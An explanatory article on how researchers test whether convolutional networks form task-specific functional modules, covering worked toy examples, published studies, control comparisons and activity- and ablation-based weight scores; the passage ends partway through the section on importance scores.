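# Testing whether convolutional networks develop task-specific functional modules

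## What a functional module in a convolutional network would be

A convolutional neural network is a program, used mostly on images, whose behaviour depends on numbers fitted to examples rather than on rules a programmer wrote. One network often does several jobs, such as naming the object in a photograph and estimating which way a face is turned. Each job may have its own part of the network, or all the jobs may use the same numbers. A functional module is a part that one job needs and the others need much less or not at all.

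Whether convolutional networks develop functional modules matters for interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs. Networks in practical use have millions of weights, too many for anyone to follow at once. If the part that handles colour were separate from the part that handles shape, a researcher could study the colour part alone, and an engineer could remove or alter it without worrying about damaging the rest. If colour and shape depend on the same weights, changing how the network handles one will probably change how it handles the other.

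### Weights, filters and channels

The smallest part of a network is the weight, a number that multiplies a signal. A unit (or artificial neuron) multiplies each of its input signals by a weight, then adds the results and a constant called the bias. Most networks then apply a nonlinear rule such as ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive totals unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its signals from the one before. Without a nonlinear rule, stacking layers would gain nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum of the original signals. Training runs examples with known answers through the network and adjusts every weight slightly, many thousands of times, to reduce the error.

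In a fully connected layer, every unit has a separate weight for every incoming signal. A convolutional layer instead uses filters, which are small blocks of weights, say three by three. The computer lays a filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the weight on top of it, and adds up the products. It then shifts the filter by one pixel and repeats this across the image, using the same nine weights at every position. The resulting map of sums is called a channel, so a layer with eight filters produces eight channels.

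A 3×3 filter might have weights of +1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and −1 in the right. In a grey image where white is 1 and black is 0, the weighted sum is 3 where white changes to black from left to right. On a plain patch, the positive and negative weights cancel to give 0. Where black changes to white, the sum is −3, which ReLU turns into 0. The resulting channel therefore maps only the white-to-black edges. According to the notes for CS231n, Stanford University's course on convolutional networks, building in the assumption that inputs are images greatly reduces the number of weights.

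### One image, two tasks

Suppose a small network receives colour images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, with three numbers (red, green, blue) for each pixel. Its two tasks are to name the digit and to name the ink colour from a list of six.

The first layer has eight filters. Each covers three by three pixels and all three colour values, so it has 27 weights, and the layer has 216 (leaving biases aside). A border of zeros around the image keeps the eight channels at 28 by 28. A fully connected layer with the same number of outputs would need 14.75 million weights. A pooling step then keeps only the largest value in each two-by-two block, which shrinks the channels to 14 by 14. The second layer has 16 filters. Each covers three by three positions across all eight incoming channels, so it has 72 weights, and the layer has 1,152.

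A value's receptive field is the patch of the original image that can influence it. This patch is three by three pixels in the first layer and eight by eight in the second, so a first-layer value can reflect a spot of colour or a bit of edge, and a second-layer value can reflect something like the bend of a stroke. Finally, the network averages each of the 16 channels over all positions, which leaves 16 numbers.

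The layers described so far form the trunk, which both tasks share. Two heads follow it, each with its own weights. The digit head uses 160 weights to turn the trunk's 16 numbers into ten scores, and the colour head uses 96 weights to turn the same numbers into six scores. Each head's answer is the digit or colour with the highest score. *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, describes this layout as the traditional one in computer vision. Another survey, *Unleashing the Power of Multi-Task Learning* (2024), gives the early example of a network that uses shared features to find landmarks on a face, estimate the pose of the head and infer facial attributes.

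The heads are modules by construction, since the colour head contributes nothing to naming the digit. The open question is whether and how the trunk's 1,368 weights divide between the tasks.

### Structure without function, and function without structure

A structural module is a group of units with strong connections to one another and weak connections to the rest of the network. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) distinguishes structural modularity from functional modularity, the degree to which parts of a network perform distinct functions. Neither implies the other, and an example with six units is enough to show this.

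Suppose the six units form three layers, with units 1 and 2 in the first, 3 and 4 in the second, and 5 and 6 in the third. Unit 1 feeds only unit 3, which feeds only unit 5. Unit 2 feeds only unit 4, which feeds only unit 6. These two chains are perfect structural modules. Suppose also that the odd chain carries the brightness of the left half of an image, and the even chain that of the right half. Task A is to report whether the whole image is bright, which requires the sum of units 5 and 6. Task B is to report which half is brighter, which requires their difference. Cutting either chain impairs both tasks, so neither chain is a functional module.

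In the opposite case, every unit feeds both units of the next layer, with a weight of +1 within its own chain and −1 to the other chain. All connections are equally strong, so their strength gives no reason to group the odd units together. Suppose that images for task A excite unit 1 and leave unit 2 at zero, that images for task B do the reverse, and that task A takes its answer from unit 5 and task B from unit 6. On an image for task A, unit 1 excites unit 3 and gives unit 4 a negative input, which ReLU sets to zero. The same happens in the next layer. Removing the even units leaves task A intact and destroys task B, while removing the odd units does the reverse. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation and treat it as strong evidence for separate functions, but it occurs here without matching structural modules.

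Trained networks show the first kind of mismatch too. Béna and Goodman built small recurrent networks (networks that feed their own state back in at each time step) from two modules of 25 units. Each module received one handwritten digit, and the right answer also depended on whether the other digit was odd or even. The researchers varied *p*, the fraction of possible links between the modules that existed. A standard score for structural modularity, *Q*, compares the links inside groups with the number expected by chance, and for this design it comes to

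*Q* = (1 − *p*) / (2(1 + *p*)),

which runs from 0 with every link present to 0.5 with none. Even above *Q* = 0.4, where fewer than one link in nine existed, the modules had specialised only weakly in their own digits. Specialisation rose sharply only close to the maximum.

These were toy networks and weren't convolutional. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) ran a more relevant test in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*. They trained a small convolutional network with fully connected later layers on photographs from 100 classes. In one version, a penalty during training pushed the weights into separate groups. They then measured how much knowing an image's class helps predict which of four groups in a fully connected layer responds most strongly. The score is 0 when the class doesn't help and can reach about 1.39. The version with grouped weights scored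 0.049 and an ordinary network 0.036, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs, so grouping the weights had almost no effect on this measure.

### Specialisation, reuse and matters of degree

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, split the functional notion of a module into two properties. A network specialises if it uses different weights for very different functions, and it reuses weights if it applies the same ones wherever the same function is needed. For example, a network that computes both *a* × *b* and (*c* + *d*) × *e* would benefit from using one multiplier for both. With specialisation, further training on one function need not disturb the weights used for another. Reuse reduces the amount of data needed, because every example that involves a multiplication trains the same multiplier.

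Convolution reuses the same filters at every position in an image, but it doesn't guarantee that different tasks will share filters. Naming a digit and naming its colour both require separating ink from paper, and the network may learn one set of filters for this or two. If it learns two, a test would find separate weights for the two tasks, and researchers might interpret them all as specialised when some perform the same function. This is a real risk, because Csordás and colleagues found specialisation but little reuse in fully connected and recurrent networks.

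Neither property is all or nothing. *Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, explains functional specialisation as the extent to which a sub-network can do a sub-task independently, and *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reserves the word "modular" for specialisation that is very pronounced, without fixing a threshold. A score can make the degree explicit. For a network with two modules and two sub-tasks, Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, took some measure *M* of how well a module serves a sub-task and computed

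(*M*<sub>own</sub> − *M*<sub>other</sub>) / (*M*<sub>own</sub> + *M*<sub>other</sub>).

If *M* is accuracy, a module that reaches 90% on its own sub-task and 30% on the other scores 0.5. A score of 1 means complete specialisation, 0 means none, and −1 means complete specialisation in the wrong sub-task. It is less clear what score a good network should have. Two tasks that both depend on finding ink should presumably share something, and Csordás and colleagues concede that the right amount of sharing is unknown for many tasks. They prefer to ask how much performance changes when particular weights are removed.

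### Active, necessary, sufficient

That preference reflects a distinction that much of the testing depends on. A weight is active in a task if it passes on a signal while the network performs the task. A set of weights is necessary if the network can't perform the task without it, and sufficient if the network can still perform the task with all other weights removed.

In the digit network, a channel can be active without being necessary for naming the digit. A red 7 strongly activates a channel that responds to red, but if the digit head gives that channel a weight near zero, naming the 7 does not depend on it. The trunk receives only the image, so its activity is the same whichever head's answer is wanted. Redundant filters can also be active without being necessary. If two filters respond to the same edge, both are active, but the network can lose either one. Béna and Goodman borrow a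 comparison from the neuroscientists Ralph Adolphs and David Anderson, who point out that an observer can learn a car's speed from its speedometer but very little about what makes the car move.

Measures of activity and of necessity can give different results in practice. Rossigneux and Haroun also switched off whichever group responded most often to a class. In the network with grouped weights, accuracy fell by 37.4 percentage points on the classes that belonged to the group and by 15.5 on the others. In the ordinary network, it fell by 32.2 and 21.6 points. By this measure, grouping the weights did increase specialisation, but the classes were spread so unevenly over the groups that the comparison is hard to trust.

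A part can also be necessary for a task without being sufficient for it. A first-layer filter may be indispensable for naming digits but cannot name any by itself. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, tested necessity and sufficiency separately in fully connected networks trained on five arithmetic rules. They silenced each weight on its own, measured how much the output for each rule changed, and selected the quarter of the weights with the largest effect on each rule. Then they kept only the selected weights and silenced all the others at once. In networks trained without a penalty to reduce the number of connections, the selected quarter only partly preserved performance on its rule. When a penalty drove many weights to zero during training, a much smaller set kept accuracy close to that of the full network.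 Weights that are individually important may or may not be enough to perform a task together, and only the second step tests whether they are.

### Where a module might lie

We can look for modules in the digit network at three levels, the finest of which is the single weight. Csordás and colleagues favour this level. They argue that units do little more than carry signals, so two functions can share a unit while using different weights. For example, one second-layer channel could serve both tasks, with some of its filter's 72 weights mattering for shape and others for colour.

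The channel is a coarser unit and easier to handle. Removing one removes a whole filter and all the input that later layers received from it, so the channel is a good choice only if each one has a single function.

The last place a module could be is in a direction, meaning a fixed combination of channels. In the earlier example of six units, whose two chains carried left and right brightness, no unit served only one task. But the sum of units 5 and 6 served only task A and their difference served only task B, so each task had its own module in a direction that combined the two units. If the sum is held constant while the difference varies, the network fails at task A but can still do task B.

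In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for such hidden modules in recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. They scored each candidate pair of modules by subtracting the larger of the two unintended losses in accuracy from the smaller of the two intended ones, counting negative results as zero. For one pair of tasks, in networks that use a smooth S-shaped activation function (tanh) instead of ReLU, sets of single units scored 0.00. Directions found by rotating the axes scored 0.37, and directions that need not be at right angles scored 0.47. Anyone who tested these networks only by removing units would have concluded that they had no modules.

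The evidence is thinner for convolutional networks. Saha and colleagues trained similar transformations to separate an image's content from its style, using the last layer before the output. In two convolutional families, VGG and ConvNeXt, the most flexible transformation gave the clearest separation. In a third, ResNet, style was hard to isolate with any of the transformations. They tested the separation by checking whether the images nearest to a given one, along the chosen directions, shared its content or its style. This test shows where the information is located, but Saha and colleagues leave for later work the experiment of removing the content directions to see whether a network stops recognising objects while still judging texture correctly.

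## Choosing the tasks, the network and the comparisons

To test for functional modules, a researcher compares how a network handles two tasks. Part of any difference will come from the images and part from the heads, and only the rest can come from modules that the trunk learned. The size of that remainder depends largely on which tasks and images the researcher picks, and on which other networks they measure for comparison.

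### Four ways to set up two tasks

The digit network described earlier has two labels for every image, the digit and the ink colour. This is the cleanest design because both tasks use the same images, so the images can't explain a difference between the tasks. But the trunk's activity is also the same for both tasks, so the researcher has to measure each weight's importance to each task rather than activity, for example by removing a weight and recording how much each head's output changes. Shi and colleagues set up their fully connected networks this way. Each pair of input numbers had a right answer under all five arithmetic rules, and a separate block of output units gave the answer for each rule.

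The heads can still produce a difference. If the trunk kept its random starting weights and only the heads learned, the digit head might come to rely on eight of the 16 channels and the colour head on the other eight. Removing one channel would then harm one task more than the other, although the trunk had learned nothing. Each head's weights also belong to a single task by design, so they shouldn't count as evidence of specialisation. Shi and colleagues included the output weights when they selected the weights that mattered for each rule, but they also reported separate figures for the three hidden layers, which are the relevant ones for learned modules.

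When one network is trained on two image datasets, such as handwritten digits and photographs of clothes, the inputs differ as well as the tasks. Digits are thin strokes on an empty background, while a coat fills most of the frame, so a filter that responds to large bright areas will be more active on clothes than on digits even before training. Each dataset usually has its own head too, so this design has both confounds. One remedy is to train a second network on the same two datasets with a shared task, such as detecting which images are upside down. If its weights divide between digits and clothes just as much, the division probably comes from the images. Different inputs may also cause real specialisation, though. Béna and Goodman found that the two modules of their recurrent networks specialised more strongly when they received letters from two separate sets than when both received digits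 from the same set.

An ordinary classifier needs no second task if each class counts as a task, as in Rossigneux and Haroun's test with 100 classes of photographs. The inputs then differ between tasks by definition, and each class has its own weights in the output layer. Accuracy on a single class can also mislead. If removing some weights makes the network answer "cat" to every image, it will score 100% on cats and 0% on everything else, and those weights will look essential for every class but cats. Recording how often the network wrongly gives each answer helps to detect this.

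In the remaining design, each image contains two objects side by side, and the tasks are to identify the left one and the right one. If both objects come from the same dataset, they look alike on average, so the tasks differ only in position. That difference is easy to misinterpret in a convolutional network.

### Two digits side by side

Suppose each image is 28 pixels high and 56 wide, with one digit in the left half and another in the right. The first layer's filters are three columns wide, so in each channel, columns 1 to 27 depend only on the left digit, columns 30 to 56 depend only on the right digit, and the two middle columns depend on both. Pooling halves the width to 28 columns. After the second layer, 12 columns still depend only on the left digit, 12 only on the right digit, and four on both.

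If a researcher keeps the left digit and changes the right one, the left part of every channel stays the same. Anyone who counts each position in a channel as a separate unit will find two groups with almost no units in common, and will find the same two groups in an untrained network.

The network applies each filter at every position, so the same weights detect edges in both the left and the right digit, and deleting a filter removes it from both halves of the image. Separate activations for the two digits are therefore not evidence that the network uses separate weights for them.

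Filters could still specialise if the two halves held different things, such as digits on the left and letters on the right. Swapping the halves would show this, because a filter that matters mainly for letters will still matter for them on the left, while activity that depends only on position will stay on the right and respond to the digits.

Position does affect the weights in later layers. The digit network averages each channel over all positions, which would remove the information about which digit was on which side. A network for two digits would therefore normally have a fully connected layer there instead, with a separate weight for every position. The second layer outputs 16 channels of 14 by 28 values, so each unit in the next layer has 6,272 incoming weights. Of these, 2,688 carry signals from the left digit only, 2,688 from the right digit only and 896 from both. A researcher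 who lists the weights that respond to each digit will again get two nearly separate lists because of how the network is built. A learned division could first appear among the units of this layer, if some of them gave nearly all their weight to the left half and others to the right.

A similar effect can occur when every task uses the same input. Shi and colleagues also trained fully connected networks on pairs of digit images with arithmetic rules. In their arithmetic set, the rule *a*² needs only one of the two numbers and *b*² only the other, so neither rule needs the weights from the other number's inputs. This alone explains some of the separation between the two rules. Over 30 training runs, the weights selected for a rule preserved more of the accuracy on that rule than on the others. How much accuracy remained on the other rules varied with the family of tasks, which Shi and colleagues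 attribute to overlap between the computations.

### What to measure alongside

An untrained network with the same layers shows how much of the apparent specialisation the architecture and the images produce without training, which can be all of it. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared convolutional networks with human brain scans. It found that an untrained network resembled V1, the first visual area of the cortex, more closely than a conventionally trained one when the images were 224 pixels wide. This lead was absent at 32 pixels, the size of the training images, so the untrained comparison needs images of the same size as those used in training.

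Trained networks can score higher than, the same as or lower than untrained ones, even within one set of experiments. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) compared trained and untrained transformers that classify recordings of brain waves. On one task, a trained model scored 0.767 and its untrained copies 0.574, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Another model scored 0.836 trained and 0.835 untrained. On a further dataset, the trained model scored about 0.57 and its untrained copies about 0.67.

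Training also changes the sizes of the weights, and a few large weights could dominate any ranking regardless of their function. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer preserves their sizes but destroys their arrangement. The researcher can shuffle all 1,152 weights of the digit network's second layer together, which evens out differences in strength between filters, or shuffle only the 72 weights inside each filter, which preserves those differences. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) used a control of the second kind in fully connected networks, keeping the total size of each unit's weights to each block of inputs but randomising how that total was divided among the weights. At the stricter of the paper's two thresholds, on average at most about one active unit in four million counted as specialised under this control, far fewer than after training. Shuffling usually ruins a network's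 accuracy, so shuffled controls suit measures of activity or connection strength better than measures of lost accuracy.

Two measurements of the same task will differ a little because they use different images. To find out how much, a researcher can split one task's images in half, select the important weights from each half separately, and compare the two sets. A common measure of their overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Suppose the sets for digit and colour have an IoU of 0.60. If the two halves of the digit data give an IoU of 0.62, nearly all the apparent difference between the tasks is noise, but if they give 0.95, most of the difference is not noise.

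*How Reliable Is Individualized Functional-Network Attribution in Resting-State fMRI Cognitive Prediction* (2026) applied this check to brain scans of 132 people. For each person, the researchers ranked seven brain networks by importance using alternate images from the scan, ranked them again using the rest, and correlated the two rankings. They also compared rankings between separate scans of each of 74 people, which is a stricter test because two halves of one scan share any peculiarities of that session.

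Overlap also needs a comparison with chance. If each of two random sets contains a fraction *q* of the weights, their expected IoU in a large layer is about

*q* / (2 − *q*).

Two random sets that each contain a quarter of the weights have an IoU of about 0.14, and two that each contain 90% have an IoU of 0.82. For sets of the larger size, even an IoU of 0.8 is slightly below chance. The size of a set may also reflect the selection rule more than the network, as with Shi and colleagues' quarter of the weights in networks trained without a penalty. In removal tests, a random set should contain the same number of weights from each layer as the selected set, since removing 100 of the digit network's 216 first-layer weights will probably do more damage than removing 100 of the 1,152 in the second layer.

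Finally, each training run starts from random weights set by a number called the seed, and the same architecture may divide its work differently with each seed. Several seeds are therefore necessary, but they don't cover every source of uncertainty. In the comparison with brain scans, five seeds gave very similar results for a later visual area, and the uncertainty that mattered came from the choice of images.

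### Networks with a known structure

A measure of modularity may be faulty, so it helps to try it first on networks where the right answer is known. One could split the digit network by hand, fixing 576 of the second layer's 1,152 weights at zero so that four of the first layer's filters feed only eight of the second layer's filters, and the other four feed only the other eight. If the digit head then uses only the first eight channels and the colour head only the other eight, a sound measure should find two modules. For the opposite case, one could train both heads to name the digit. Both would then depend on the same information from the trunk, so any strong separation would have to come from the heads' different starting weights or from noise.

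The order in which a computer stores the channels shouldn't affect the answer either. If a researcher reorders the first layer's filters and makes the matching change to the second layer's weights, the network computes exactly what it did before. Shuffling the weights, by contrast, changes what it computes. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), a study of whether the language model Claude can tell a network's task from its weights, used such reordering as a control. The researchers confirmed on 4,096 random inputs that the outputs changed by less than 0.00001, although the control proved close to trivial for Claude.

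Networks with either complete separation between modules or none are an easy test. Béna and Goodman could set the number of links between the two modules in their recurrent networks, so these networks provide a graded test.

### Béna and Goodman's two modules

Each module receives one handwritten digit. The network has to answer with one of the digits if both are odd or both are even, and with the other digit if one is odd and the other even. A module therefore needs only one bit from its neighbour, whether the neighbour's digit is odd or even, and doesn't have to identify that digit itself. Each module has its own output units, and the network's answer comes from the module with the largest output value.

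In the 2021 version, which had 100 units in each module, Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways. In one, they froze a trained module, retrained only its output weights to name a digit, and compared its accuracy on its own digit with its accuracy on the other. The simplest form of this test could not measure specialisation, because modules with random, untrained weights also scored very well. Their 100 units carried so much information about the image that the new output weights could identify the digit even though the module was untrained. Béna and Goodman therefore put a layer of only five units before the output, enough to carry the digit's identity but little else about the image.

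Béna and Goodman's next measure used weight masks, lists of zeros and ones that mark which weights to keep. They trained each mask so that the network could identify one digit with only 5% of its weights, then counted how many of those weights lay in each module. Masks can find working sub-networks even among random weights, so they checked that masks performed substantially better on trained networks. The last measure was the correlation between a module's activity on two examples that shared one digit but not the other. If a module specialises in its own digit, its activity should hardly change when only the other digit does.

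All three measures rose as the links became sparser. The mask measure began to rise early, but rose only slightly until fewer than about 11% of the possible links remained. The other two didn't rise until fewer than 1% remained, or fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible links in each direction.

The 2025 paper replaced the masks with ablation, in which Béna and Goodman trained a shared output layer to name the digits from both modules and then silenced one module. They also corrected each measure for its baseline. If *M* is a module's score on a digit and *b* the score that indicates no relationship, the corrected score is

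(*M* − *b*) / (1 − *b*).

For accuracy on ten digits, *b* is 0.1, so a module that names the first digit 91% of the time and the second 19% of the time has corrected scores of 0.9 and 0.1. The difference, *F* = 0.8, is the module's preference for the first digit. The specialisation of the whole network is

|*F*<sub>1</sub> − *F*<sub>2</sub>| / 2,

where *F*<sub>1</sub> and *F*<sub>2</sub> are the preferences of the two modules. If the other module has the opposite preference, −0.8, the network scores 0.8. If it also prefers the first digit by 0.8, the network scores 0, because the modules haven't divided the work.

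On all three measures, strong specialisation again required extremely sparse links, but other factors also affected it. Specialisation did not appear when the two digits were usually the same, because recognising one then reveals the other. It increased when the modules had fewer units, especially when both modules received both digits. In that case, specialisation appeared once a single module was too small to recognise both. A shared output layer also increased specialisation. With separate outputs, one module often made all the decisions, so it had to recognise both digits. The measures count this as less specialisation, although Béna and Goodman point out that making decisions and supplying information are arguably different functions.

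Specialisation also changed while a network was processing a single example. When the modules were densely linked, specialisation dropped as soon as they exchanged signals, so the result depended on when the researchers measured it.

*Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* describes recurrent networks that similarly failed to specialise. On a memory task with two independent channels, two predefined groups of units developed mixed responses unless training also reduced the information the groups shared.

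If these findings carry over to convolutional networks, a network with many more filters than it needs may show no modules when trained on two tasks that would produce modules in a narrower one. A researcher who trains only one size could easily attribute the lack of modules to the tasks when spare capacity caused it.

### A network with two branches

*What Matters in Branch Specialization?*, a paper submitted to a 2021 workshop, used partly convolutional networks. The images were 32-by-32-pixel Gabor patches, which are blurred patches of parallel stripes. Each network had to output the angle of the stripes and the average colour, which in these single-channel images means the average brightness. Each image went to two branches that joined only in the final output layer. One branch had two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones, and the other had only two fully connected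 layers.

To see which branch served which task, the researchers set one branch's final outputs to zero and measured the error. Without the fully connected branch, the error on angle stayed at 0.0074. Without the convolutional branch, it rose to 0.3367, the same as with both branches removed. The pattern was reversed for colour, a double dissociation that occurred with all ten seeds. Changing how much each task counted in training did not change the division of tasks between the branches.

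The researchers expected this outcome because convolution suits finding the angle of an edge and a fully connected layer suits averaging brightness. They also built the separation into the network, so the result doesn't show that an undivided trunk would split the same way. The evidence about filters is even weaker, because about 96% of the convolutional branch's 265,612 weights and biases are in its fully connected layers. The paper does cite *Branch Specialization* (2021) for evidence that branches can form in networks designed without them.

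The researchers then used two identical convolutional branches and replaced colour with the size of the pattern. They also tried training on one task at a time, switching after a fixed number of epochs (passes through the training images). The errors on angle were:

| Branches and training | Intact | Less useful branch removed | More useful branch removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different branches, angle and colour together | 0.0074 | 0.0074 | 0.3367 | 0.3367 |
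| Identical branches, angle and size together | 0.0079 | 0.0498 | 0.2724 | 0.3381 |
| Identical branches, switching every epoch | 0.0065 | 0.0065 | 0.3392 | 0.3392 |
| Identical branches, switching every ten epochs | 0.0835 | 0.1247 | 0.2453 | 0.3397 |

*What Matters in Branch Specialization?* reports that identical branches trained on both tasks together specialized in different tasks with all five seeds, although both sometimes contributed to angle. The details are hard to reconcile with this. The researchers labelled whichever branch mattered more for size "conv 1", but the average error on angle was also lower with conv 1. Read literally, this means that one branch was better at both tasks. The labels may be mixed up, because identical branches have no fixed identity across seeds. A researcher has to match them before averaging, and the choice of labels can affect the result.

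Switching every ten epochs spread each task over both branches, and the paper concludes that the training schedule can control specialisation. But with that schedule, the intact network's error on angle was nearly 13 times as high as with switching every epoch, so the more even division may partly reflect poor learning.

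## Ranking weights by their activity on each task

The least compute-intensive way to look for functional modules is to run a trained network on each task's images and record which weights carry strong signals. If different weights carry strong signals on different tasks, the network may have divided its work among them. This method requires no further training and leaves the network intact.

Two tasks on the same images would get identical rankings, because the trunk's activity is the same for both. So in the examples below, the digit network's second task is instead to name articles of clothing in photographs of the same size.

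### Computing the score

The signal that a weight passes on is the weight *w* multiplied by its input *x*. A convolutional weight does this multiplication at every position, so one image produces hundreds of signals. The activity score is their average size:

*A*(*w*) = mean of |*w* × *x*| over all images and positions.

Without the absolute value, negative weights would rank below positive ones in any layer whose inputs come from ReLU, even though a strong negative signal affects a unit just as much as a strong positive one. The procedure has five steps:

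1. Take the same number of images for each task, leaving out those used in training.
2. Run the first task's images through the network and record the inputs to each layer.
3. Compute *A*(*w*) for every weight in the trunk.
4. Rank the weights within each layer, because the typical size of signals differs between layers for reasons unrelated to the tasks.
5. Do the same for the second task and compare the two rankings layer by layer.

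This score is a working definition, not a standard measure. Its closest published relative comes from pruning, the practice of removing weights to make a network smaller. Dekhovich, Sluiter and colleagues (2021), in *Neural network relief*, averaged |*w* × *x*| over images in the same way, but then divided it by the total arriving at the same unit:

share(*w*) = *A*(*w*) / (sum of *A* over all weights into the unit + |*b*|),

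where *b* is the unit's bias. In convolutional layers, they gave a single score to the whole block of weights that links one input channel to one filter, so their method doesn't rank those weights individually.

The division removes the effect of a filter's scale. Suppose someone multiplies all the weights and the bias of one first-layer filter by ten, and divides by ten every second-layer weight applied to its channel. ReLU and pooling preserve the factor of ten, so the network's outputs stay the same. The activity scores of the filter's 27 weights become ten times as high, which may move them to the top of the first layer's ranking, but their shares don't change. A researcher who ranks by *A*(*w*) across a whole layer should therefore check the result against a ranking within each filter.

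Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, used a similar score on transformers. They multiplied the size of each weight by the size of its input, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared values. This measure tended to work better than others, including the sum of absolute values, which would give the same ranking as *A*(*w*). They also found that comparing weights within each output unit worked better than comparing them across a layer, but saw no such trend when they pruned image classifiers.

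These pruning experiments offer some evidence that low-ranked weights matter less. When Sun and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the weights from the language model LLaMA-7B, its average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.0% to 54.2%. Removing the smallest weights instead, regardless of their inputs, lowered it to 46.9%. Dekhovich and colleagues kept less than 2% of the weights of a convolutional network and lost only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy on small photographs from ten classes. However, they retrained the network after removing weights, so the remaining weights could compensate for the removed ones. Both experiments show that a network can do without many low-scoring weights, but they don't establish that every high-scoring weight is necessary.

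### Comparing two rankings

One way to compare two rankings is to correlate them. If *d* is the difference between a weight's two ranks and there are *n* weights without ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. It uses every weight in the layer, including the hundreds that pass on almost nothing, so it can be high even when the top-ranked weights differ greatly. Suppose a layer has 1,000 weights, and two tasks rank them identically except that the first hundred and the second hundred trade places. Each of these 200 weights moves by 100 ranks, so the squared differences add up to two million. The correlation is still 0.988, even though the two tasks have no weights in common among their top hundred.

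The other way is to count how many weights appear near the top of both rankings. In an invented example, a layer has 1,000 weights and the researcher takes the top 100 for each task. Two random sets of 100 would share 10 weights on average, since each weight in one set has a one-in-ten chance of being in the other. The top sets for two halves of the digit images share 90 weights, and those for the digit and clothing tasks share 60.

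| Invented comparison | Weights shared | IoU | Rescaled overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random sets | 10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Digits and clothes | 60 | 0.43 | 0.625 |
| Two halves of the digit images | 90 | 0.82 | 1 |

The last column places the overlap between tasks on a scale from chance to the most that noise allows:

(60 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.625.

After correcting for chance and noise, the two tasks share about five-eighths as much as they could. Rescaling the IoU values instead of the counts would give 0.49, because IoU isn't linear in the number of shared weights. Either method is acceptable, but a researcher has to say which one they used.

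The ceiling comes from rankings on half the images, which are noisier than rankings on the full set, so a fair comparison between tasks has to use samples of that size too. The clothing task also needs its own split, because clothes vary more than digits and may give a lower ceiling. About 95% of random pairs would share between 5 and 16 weights. An overlap of 60 is far above that range, but it may still have nothing to do with what the tasks have in common.

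### Why similar images give similar rankings

A weight is the same number at every position and for every image, so it can be taken outside the average:

*A*(*w*) = |*w*| × mean of |*x*|.

The magnitude |*w*| is fixed after training, so it is the same for both tasks. Only the mean input can differ between tasks, and it is practically the same for all weights applied to the same input channel. (It differs slightly among the nine positions in a three-by-three filter because of the edges of the image.) The ranking can therefore differ between tasks only if the relative activity of the input channels differs.

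In the digit network's second layer, each of the eight input channels feeds 144 weights, nine in each of the 16 filters. If channel 3 is twice as active on clothes as on digits, all 144 scores double, and their order relative to one another stays the same. If one filter used channel 3 to recognise digits and another used it to recognise clothes, the activity score couldn't detect the difference, even though this is the kind of division the researcher is looking for. For all 1,152 weights in the layer, the score contains only eight numbers that depend on the task, and they describe the output of the first layer.

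The problem is worse in the first layer, because its inputs are the pixels. The scores of its 216 weights depend on the task only through three averages, one each for red, green and blue. If all the images are grey, these averages are equal, and switching from digits to clothes multiplies every score by the same factor. The two rankings are then identical except for small effects at the edges of the image. This would be true whether the network was trained, untrained or had its weights shuffled. In colour images, the rankings differ only to the extent that one set of images is redder or bluer than the other. Two tasks whose images have similar colours are therefore almost certain to appear to share the first layer, whatever the network has learned.

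A few large weights can also top the ranking for every task, even when the tasks rely on quite different channels. A weight of 0.5 will outrank a weight of 0.05 unless the smaller weight's input channel is more than ten times as active. Sun and colleagues worked on language models, where this matters less because large models have a few signals about 100 times as strong as the rest. When all inputs are of similar strength, ranking by activity is almost the same as ranking by weight size.

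One can measure how much overlap the large weights produce alone by randomly reassigning the clothing task's eight channel averages to the second layer's input channels and ranking the weights again. This gives the overlap expected if the two tasks used unrelated channels. If it were 50 in the invented example, 50 would be a better floor than 10, and the rescaled overlap would drop from 0.625 to (60 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 0.25. One can also compare the channel averages directly, without the weights, since the averages are the only part of the score that depends on the task.

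### Counting only active positions

To make the score depend on the filter as well as its input, the researcher counts a signal only at positions where the filter's output, after ReLU, is above zero, and records zero everywhere else. The average input then differs between filters because they are active at different positions.

In this example, the earlier edge filter, with +1 in its left column and −1 in its right, has a bias of −0.5. One set of images has vertical stripes and the other has horizontal ones, both with two white lines (1) followed by two black lines (0). Half the pixels in each set are white, so every +1 or −1 weight has an ordinary activity score of 0.5 on both sets.

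On the vertical stripes, the filter is active at half the positions, where white changes to black. At those positions, the left weights are over white pixels and the right weights are over black ones, so under the new rule the left weights keep their score of 0.5 and the right weights drop to 0. On the horizontal stripes, the two columns always cancel out and the bias makes the total negative, so the filter is never active and all its weights score 0. The ordinary score was the same for both sets of images, but the new score shows that this filter responds only to vertical stripes.

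The comparison with an untrained network is still necessary. The new rule also has a flaw, because it gives the right-hand weights a score of 0 on both sets of images even though the filter would respond to horizontal stripes too without them.

### Importance scores

To find out whether a network needs a weight, the researcher can set it to zero and measure what happens. In their fully connected networks, Shi and colleagues did this with the following ablation score, written here for one task:

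*S*(*w*) = mean over images of ‖*f* − *f*<sub>without *w*</sub>‖²,

where *f* is the list of output values for the task and the double bars mean that the differences are squared and added up.

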